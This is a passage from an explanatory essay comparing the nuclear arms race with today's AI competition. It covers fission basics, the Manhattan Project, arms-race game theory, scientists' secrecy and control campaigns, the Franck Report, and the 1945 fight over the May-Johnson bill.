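# The nuclear arms race as a precedent for competition in AI

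## What was the nuclear arms race, and why is AI compared with it?

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more, and more powerful, nuclear weapons during the Cold War, the decades of hostility between them after the Second World War. In any arms race, each side builds weapons faster because it fears what the other has or will have. This one grew out of a wartime effort to get the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. By the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016).

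Many of the physicists who made nuclear weapons possible also tried to prevent the arms race, or at least to limit it. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) now often cite that history, some as a model for winning a race and others as a warning against entering one.

### Fission, fissile material and two kinds of bomb

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from the nucleus, the dense core of protons and neutrons in an atom. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

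In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus broke into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons. Together, the pieces weighed less than the original nucleus. *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history (Gosling, 2010), explains that the missing mass had turned into energy. The physicist Otto Frisch, who worked out the theory with his aunt Lise Meitner, named the process fission.

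Splitting one nucleus releases far too little energy to matter outside a laboratory. But it also releases neutrons, usually two, and each can split another nucleus and release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, the number doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium-235. The reaction keeps going only if there is enough material, packed densely enough, for neutrons to hit nuclei before they escape. The smallest amount that works is called the critical mass. In the Hiroshima bomb, an explosive charge shot one piece of uranium-235 at another, each too small to sustain a chain reaction on its own. Modern weapons use explosives to squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain one.

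Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because it is mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive reaction. Bomb-makers have to concentrate the rare isotope, uranium-235, in a process called enrichment. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them using their difference in weight, which is only about one percent. This takes many repeated steps in large plants. The alternative is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, but the radiation forces them to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which means enriched uranium or plutonium.

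Wartime spending shows that producing the fissile material was the hard part. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at about $1.9 billion in dollars of the time. About 84 percent went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, while about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) adds that many scientists at first doubted whether to pursue a bomb at all, because separating the isotopes seemed to require an impossible amount of industry.

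The material for a bomb has since become easier to obtain. According to Ord, wartime teams gave up on the centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium, but small groups later made it work about fifty times more efficiently than the other methods. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply for long. A state that wants a bomb still needs special plants, which outsiders can look for, and kilograms of a particular metal, which inspectors can weigh.

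A hydrogen bomb adds a second stage, fusion, to an atomic bomb. Fusion is the reverse of fission. Light nuclei, in this case forms of hydrogen, join into heavier ones and release energy, but only at enormous temperature and pressure. X-rays from a fission explosion compress and heat the fusion fuel until it ignites, and the neutrons it releases split more uranium in a surrounding layer. A plain fission bomb tends to blow itself apart before most of its material has reacted, which makes very large ones hard to build. In theory, the two-stage design has no such limit. The first full test, in November 1952, had the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thermonuclear Weapons* (2022). Because the trigger is an atomic bomb, a country still needs fissile material and must be able to build an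 atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb.

### The Manhattan Project and the logic of a race

News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939. Several of those most alarmed were refugees from fascism, among them the Hungarian Leo Szilard, who helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt that August. Einstein warned that very powerful bombs had become conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee, which did little. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the effort as in the first three. The effort grew after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved production in January 1942, and that summer the army's Manhattan Engineer District took over construction, which is why the effort is called the Manhattan Project. General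 Leslie Groves ran it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy's online history *Manhattan Project*.

German scientists studied fission throughout the war, but Gosling judges that Germany, the rival the Allies feared, was little nearer to a weapon at the end than at the beginning. The Allies did not know this until an intelligence mission looked into the German work in 1944. By then the American plants were under construction, and work continued after the original reason for it had gone. The United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union, its wartime ally, tested its own bomb in August 1949. From then on the race had two real contestants, the superpowers, which had by far the greatest military power in the world.

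An arms race can develop even if nobody wants war. Suppose two neighbouring states have ten bombers each, and neither plans to attack the other. The first cannot see into the other's hangars or be sure of its intentions, so it orders five more bombers to be safe. The second cannot tell whether these are for protection or attack, so it orders ten. The first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Some rounds later, each has fifty bombers, both have spent heavily, and either could do the other far more harm than before. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

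Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers two models of an arms race, which call for different remedies. Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that strategists of the 1950s often used the Prisoner's Dilemma. Applied to weapons, it assumes that each state would most like to be the only one armed, followed by neither state arming, both arming, and, last, being the only one unarmed. Each state is then better off arming whatever its rival does, so both arm, even though both would prefer that neither did. In the Stag Hunt, which Kluth also discusses, each side most wants joint restraint and arms only because it doubts that the other will hold back.

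The two frightened neighbours are in a Stag Hunt. They need reassurance, which they can get from verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, inspections are not enough, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by cheating. Cheating has to leave the state worse off, for example because its rival will probably find out and retaliate in the next round. A government seldom knows which of the two games its rival is playing, and much of the dispute over arms control, then and now, stems from this uncertainty.

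The main events run from the discovery of fission to the first agreements on strategic arms, the long-range weapons with which the superpowers could strike each other's territory. Most of the dates up to 1946 come from Gosling's chronology, and the dates of the treaties and strategic arms talks come from lists by PBS and the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
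| August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the atomic bomb |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| June 1945 | Project scientists in Chicago issue the Franck Report |
| July 16, 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
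| November 1945 | Project scientists found the Federation of Atomic Scientists |
| June 14, 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control |
| August 1, 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| November 1, 1952 | The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb |
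| March 1954 | The United States carries out the Bravo test in the Pacific |
| July 1955 | Bertrand Russell releases the Russell-Einstein Manifesto |
| July 1957 | The first Pugwash conference of scientists meets |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| August 5, 1963 | Three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| July 1, 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks begin |
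| May 1972 | The superpowers sign the first strategic arms agreements |

### Who compares AI with the bomb

Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that, out of dozens of analogies for AI, the one with nuclear weapons has become dominant. People use it for quite different purposes.

Some people want a race for advanced AI and want to win it. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or beats human abilities in every area of thinking. It asked for multiyear contracts for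 AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies.

On February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched its uranium. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), and he promised that the United States would win the global AI race. *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), from the local radio station WUOT, reports that he also spoke of an "AI arms race". That November, President Donald Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order itself was much more modest than that comparison, calling for a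 shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models for research, which the Department of Energy would run.

Some people who compare AI with the nuclear arms race focus on the mobilisation and victory of the 1940s. That is an odd race to choose, because Germany was nowhere near building a bomb and the long contest with the Soviet Union came after the victory.

Others use the same history as a warning. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms race. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion essay in Common Dreams, casts the heads of AI companies as successors to the nuclear strategists of the Cold War. It draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and with it responsibility. The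 claim about influence is harder to accept than the one about responsibility, because it needs evidence of what scientists achieved in the 1940s and 1950s.

Third, people use the comparison to look for ways to control AI. In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants needed to make them, under an international authority. Gibbons notes that people who want rules for AI now study the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or propose a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Kluth wants the United States and China to slow down together and verify that they have. According to the organisers' account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), specialists at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 thought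 the agency might be a poor model, partly because private companies, not governments, drive AI research. Scholars who have reviewed the analogy also disagree about how far it holds.

Ord had a more modest aim. He treated the atomic bomb as a well-documented case of people building a technology they knew would change the world. He likened it to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can offer hints but can't serve as a map. Writing in 2022, he hoped that AI would escape the dynamic of an arms race because it was not a weapon and the world was not on the brink of total war. Trump's 2025 order was based on the premise that America was already in a race.

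### What would count as restraint

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to develop, with other states, tools that could slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,300 signed it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*. The atomic scientists, the physicists, chemists and engineers of the wartime project who organised politically from 1945, were in a similar position. Both cases raise the question of whether warnings from the people who build a powerful technology can restrain a race to develop it.

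Restraint in an arms race can mean four things, and a campaign may fail at one but succeed at another. Preventing a race means it never starts. Delaying it means a step such as a first test or a new kind of weapon comes later than it otherwise would. Limiting it means the competitors continue but accept a bound on numbers, types, testing or speed. Ending it means they stop building up, even if they keep what they have. Petitions, headlines and new organisations don't count as restraint, though they may lead to it.

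The fact that a race slowed after someone warned against it also does not show that the warning slowed it. Governments slow down because of cost, a bad fright, or the belief that they have enough weapons. Crediting the scientists requires some evidence that the decision-makers listened to them, or would have decided differently without them. A warning can even have the opposite effect. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him about a dangerous technology, and Roosevelt responded by starting the American programme.

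## What did scientists try before the bomb was used?

Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, soon after leaving Nazi Germany for England, he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists were not interested. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that they thought the reaction would not work, suspected Szilard of wanting money from his patent, and disliked secrecy in science on principle. They were right that the reaction would not work, because nobody knew of fission yet and Szilard was considering the wrong elements.

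### The campaign for secrecy

The discovery of fission gave Szilard the reaction he had been looking for. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction now depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and he wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He thought Enrico Fermi, newly arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris were the most likely to find it. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten percent, which he considered remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if "we may die of it". Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unproven danger and Szilard by assuming it was real.

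On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists in New York might decide to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi's teams at Columbia had found the same thing that month. Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the teams' papers.

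Szilard and his friends then worked out a scheme to meet the most obvious objection, that scientists who kept quiet would lose the credit. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium agreed to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the scheme would work. By early April the scheme mainly needed the French to agree.

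The Paris group had several reasons to refuse the secrecy pact. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed discoveries to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have been more persuasive. Even if everyone complied, copies of the papers were likely to reach Germany. The secret also seemed to be out already, because a journalist had wrongly reported in an American news release that the Washington group had announced the French result.

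Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. On April 22, *Nature* published his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Columbia released its papers too. Szilard had narrowly failed to prevent publication, and that failure helped start the programmes he feared.

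American physicists began to censor themselves a year later, without any order from the government. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. At Szilard's urging, Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting what became the plutonium route to a bomb. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a key step on that route without seeing its significance. Colleagues protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists could publish on the subject.

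Of the results kept secret, Fermi's graphite measurement is the most likely to have hindered Germany. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they cause more fissions. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. German scientists also worked out the plutonium route for themselves that July. Secrecy even alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that an American bomb project existed when well-known names disappeared from the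 journals.

Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether he was a good example of someone foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. She concluded, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that Szilard made several important predictions correctly, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. He did get many sensitive results withheld, which probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone. But Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may have made little difference.

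### Einstein's letter and the German bomb

By the summer of 1939 Szilard wanted the American government to act. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to ask him to warn Belgium. Alexander Sachs, an economist with contacts in the White House, advised them to write to President Roosevelt instead and offered to deliver the letter. Szilard drafted the letter. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) told the president that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future". The letter was dated August 2, but Roosevelt did not receive it until mid-October.

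The committee that Roosevelt set up met on October 21. An army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that in that case the army could perhaps manage with a smaller budget. The physicists left with a promise of a few thousand dollars for graphite. Szilard later complained that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. Although he had been the leading advocate of secrecy, in February 1940 he threatened to publish his reactor paper unless the government took action, because he feared delay more than disclosure.

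The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Einstein's letter probably had no effect on when the bomb was made, although popular histories often begin the Manhattan Project with it. He thought a committee like the one that followed the letter would have appeared anyway. In his account, the turning point was the British report of 1941 that judged a bomb feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed the report away. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, travelled to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and convinced leading American scientists of the report's conclusions. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then took over the work and pushed it towards production. Grace also concluded that the committee did not cause the later acceleration.

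This makes Einstein less important, but the scientists' fear of Germany matters just as much, because the British effort had grown out of a secret memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists who were as worried about a Nazi bomb as Szilard was.

Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. That summer, the Americans moved from research to construction. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Manhattan Project was therefore racing a country that had no full bomb programme. He sees the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. He thinks the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by about a decade, because the United States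 would have struggled to justify such a crash programme without the war and their advocacy. If the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, the prospects for international control might have been much better.

How damning this is depends on what the Allies could have known, and in June 1942 they knew very little. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He reasonably assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues, but he also assumed that their government would make the same choice as the American government, which turned out to be wrong. The warning also served his interests, since he wanted more resources for his laboratory.

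Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Britain already had the answer that summer. An informant at the Norwegian heavy-water plant had reported that its shipments were going to only two German addresses, at least one of them academic. This is a popular account, and the inference is weak. Small deliveries to laboratories suggest research, but they could also precede a larger project, and they reveal nothing about uranium enrichment, which does not need heavy water.

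Better evidence about Germany's bomb program arrived in 1943. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew as early as that summer that Germany would not get a bomb. British intelligence had reached the same conclusion by the end of the year, partly because it could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the necessary industry. The Americans received this assessment, and General Groves replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely but that he could not disregard it while any doubt remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, the Allied intelligence mission concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

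The mistake was excusable in 1942 but much less so two years later. A reassessment at the end of 1943 would still have been early enough to matter, since by Ord's figures the United States spent 51 percent of the programme's money in 1944. But Groves would not stop fearing a German bomb without proof that none existed, and intelligence could hardly have supplied that proof before Germany's defeat. Belfield's estimate of ten years is much more speculative, because stopping in 1944 would have left the Americans with half-built plants and most of the necessary knowledge, and the Soviet Union had been receiving Allied secrets from its spies since 1941.

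### Bohr and Rotblat

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race. He proposed that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, while the three were still allies, and begin discussing joint control. In a memorandum of July 1944, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, he warned that without an agreement any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

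Bohr had better access to Churchill and Roosevelt than any other scientist who urged restraint. He saw Churchill on May 16, 1944, and irritated him. He saw Roosevelt on August 26, and Roosevelt encouraged him and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. The two leaders met in September and agreed to *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project. They rejected the proposal to inform the world with a view to international control, insisted on "the utmost secrecy", and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but if so, Roosevelt changed his mind in less than four weeks.

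It is hard to say what Bohr's plan would have achieved. Ord points out that the Allies had little to lose by telling Stalin, whose spies had already told him a good deal, but Roosevelt and Churchill did not know that. There is also little reason to think Stalin would have given up a bomb of his own in return for being told about theirs.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project instead. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Bohr also talked to him about a coming arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned towards the end of the year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to go home. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on his request, and the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file accusing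 Rotblat of spying. Rotblat refuted the accusations, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat also described why others stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by shortening the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

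Rotblat's own account of his resignation, which he published only in 1985, may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays the argument of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris, where Joliot-Curie was by then a known Communist, and Chadwick had an interest in removing everyone who was not British. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version "but no less noble". Whatever his motives, Rotblat's resignation could not have started a movement, because nobody could explain it to anyone.

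### The Franck Report and the petition

The most organised warnings came from Compton's laboratory in Chicago. Its scientists had done much of their work on fissile material by the spring of 1945 and had time to think about what came next. On June 2, Compton briefed them about the government's deliberations. A committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, then wrote a report to the secretary of war and finished it on June 11.

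In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (formally the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*), Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that neither secrecy nor a larger stockpile than anyone else's would protect the United States. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and having more bombs would not prevent a surprise attack. In the summary, they predicted that the American monopoly would not last "more than a few years". Without effective international control, they wrote, a nuclear arms race was "certain to ensue" once the United States revealed the weapon.

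Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, explains that the scientists expected a surprise attack on Japan to destroy the trust needed for an agreement, because other countries would not believe that a nation which had secretly built and suddenly used the bomb wanted to abolish it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first. They also suggested rationing uranium ore and tracking its use, because no state could rely on another's signed promise for its survival.

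The report reached the Scientific Panel, made up of the senior physicists Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. The panel advised the Interim Committee, the group of top officials handling policy on the bomb. It had looked for a way to persuade Japan to surrender without killing anyone, but replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On June 21 the Interim Committee decided in favour of using the bomb on Japan without warning. According to Vaynman, neither group seriously considered the proposals for international control. The panel had addressed how to defeat Japan, while Franck's committee was mainly concerned with how to avoid the next arms race.

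Most of the forecast came true. The first Soviet test came four years after the American one. Houghton notes that American intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and politicians had generally agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date. Spying explains part of the difference, but historians often estimate that it saved the Soviets only one or two years, so the forecast of "a few years" would have been right even without it. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. The arms race also happened, but this doesn't prove that control would have prevented it, because nobody put control into effect.

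It is harder to tell whether a demonstration would have helped. Ord reports that the Soviets expanded their programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work. A successful demonstration would have proved the same thing, so it could have helped only by preserving trust between Washington and Moscow, and there was not much to preserve.

Chicago's scientists disagreed about using the bomb on Japan. On July 12 the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of them. Forty-six percent favored a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new opportunity to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15 percent would have left the method to the military. "Military demonstration" was vague enough to cover an attack on a Japanese target, so both sides could find support in the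 result. Edward Teller, who had backed Szilard's secrecy campaign, suggested that month that using the bomb in war might improve the chances of peace by showing people how terrible it was.

Szilard tried once more with a petition to President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) reminded Truman that the scientists had worked in fear of a German atomic attack, a danger that had now passed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and still refused them, and to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. About seventy people signed the version of July 17. It never reached Truman. Ord says it went through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it. Byrnes had told Szilard at an earlier meeting that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In Ord's judgement, the petition's main effect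 was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

### Secrecy and the chain of command

In 1941, Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt chose to keep American scientists out of such policy questions, which he gave to a small political committee. Bush instructed the scientists to build the bomb and not to discuss policy. Franck's committee partly accepted this division of labour. In the preamble to *The "Franck Report"* (1945), its members denied that they could "speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy".

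The secrecy that isolated the scientists had begun partly with Szilard, who wanted to keep information from Hitler. Wellerstein traces this secrecy from individual scientists withholding papers, through Breit's committee and Bush's civilian organisation, to the army's security system. By 1945 military discipline enforced the same habits, and scientists could not compare views across laboratories or appeal to anyone outside. They could send warnings only upwards, through the people responsible for finishing the bomb.

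Yet better access might not have changed the decision. Bohr spoke to both leaders in person and failed to persuade them. Bush feared a secret arms race and lobbied Stimson during the war for international control. On April 25, 1945, less than two weeks after Truman became president, Stimson told him that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, was "a primary question of our foreign relations" (Stimson, 1945, *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*). The officials knew about the danger of an arms race but put winning the war first. The scientists would have needed pressure from Congress or the public to change those priorities, but neither could debate a weapon that remained secret until August 6.

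## What did the scientists' organisations win after Hiroshima?

The bombing of Hiroshima ended the secrecy that had kept the atomic scientists from taking their case to newspapers and Congress. Within weeks they had formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Their one clear victory was civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. They did not get international control, which they wanted most, and by 1950 they had lost most of their influence.

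### The organisations

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago formed in September 1945 at the laboratory that had produced the Franck Report. Its members included Szilard, Franck and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007), and in December it began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The scientists' associations said little in public for about two months, at the War Department's request, until a bill in Congress prompted them to speak out in October. By the end of that month, scientists from every major laboratory of the Manhattan Project had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists early in 1946.

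Most of the activists were young. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) reports that only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. The senior physicists who already advised the government, including Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, stayed outside the movement. The Federation of American Scientists started with a small office and one secretary. By 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*.

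Its most successful publication was *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays published in early 1946. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in PeaceVoice's *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* that it sold more than 100,000 copies. In his essay, Einstein called for an organisation above the nations that could prevent any of them from waging war. Scientists also lectured to citizens' groups, spoke on the radio and wrote for popular magazines. In December 1946 they set up a separate body, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, for teaching rather than political agitation.

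In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose main job was to raise money for this work. At a press conference in Princeton that November, the committee announced a campaign for $1 million, which Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) put at about $10 million in today's dollars. "There is no secret and there is no defense," Einstein (1947) wrote in a fundraising appeal the following January.

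The scientists argued mainly that there was no secret, as the Franck Report had already argued, and no defence, because even a few bombs getting through could destroy a city. They concluded that only world control could protect anyone, including Americans. They were experts on the first two points, which concerned science and weapons. The third was a political conclusion, and somebody could accept the first two and still decide that the safest course was to have the most bombs.

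### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

The scientists began to speak out in response to a War Department bill, which two lawyers had drafted with the wartime Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy doing the daily work. Military officers could have held both posts. The commission would have taken custody of uranium ore, plants, patents and technical information, and had power over fission research on any scale. Accounts of the penalties for breaking its security rules differ. Drueding gives a maximum of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, rising to thirty years and $300,000 for anyone who meant to harm the United States. He relies on Smith's *A peril and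 a hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement. Garisto's *December 1945* (2021) also gives ten years but puts the fine at $10,000.

Many scientists called this military control. Drueding thinks the bill was not an open grab for power by the army, since it allowed officers in the top posts but did not require them. But the Chicago scientists expected an army man as administrator and a navy man as his deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy to supervise them. They also worried that the bill contained little about peaceful uses and made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a scientist abroad would read the bill and conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

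May held one day of hearings, on October 9, and heard four supporters of the bill: the secretary of war, General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, another of the government's wartime science administrators. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening to read the copies of the bill that Szilard had brought back. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, wrote to the head of the Los Alamos association that his confidence in their leaders was "shaken", though he believed the leaders had never had a chance to see the bill. Two days after the hearing, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram endorsing the bill, hoping to quiet the protest. Many of the activists took it as an insult.

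The scientists' views of the bill reflected their wartime experience. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the army had kept each group's work secret from the others, and the scientists there wanted no more of that secrecy. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists with clearance could talk freely inside the fence. They trusted him, and he assured them that he was working to improve the bill. He was a weak advocate for it, though, telling a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill."

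The opponents of the bill worked out of a Washington hotel, while the laboratories kept in touch by telephone and telegram. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. Their allies outside science included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how this pressure forced May to hold a second day of hearings on October 18, when Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton, who had not signed his colleagues' telegram, also testified against it and objected to the security rules.

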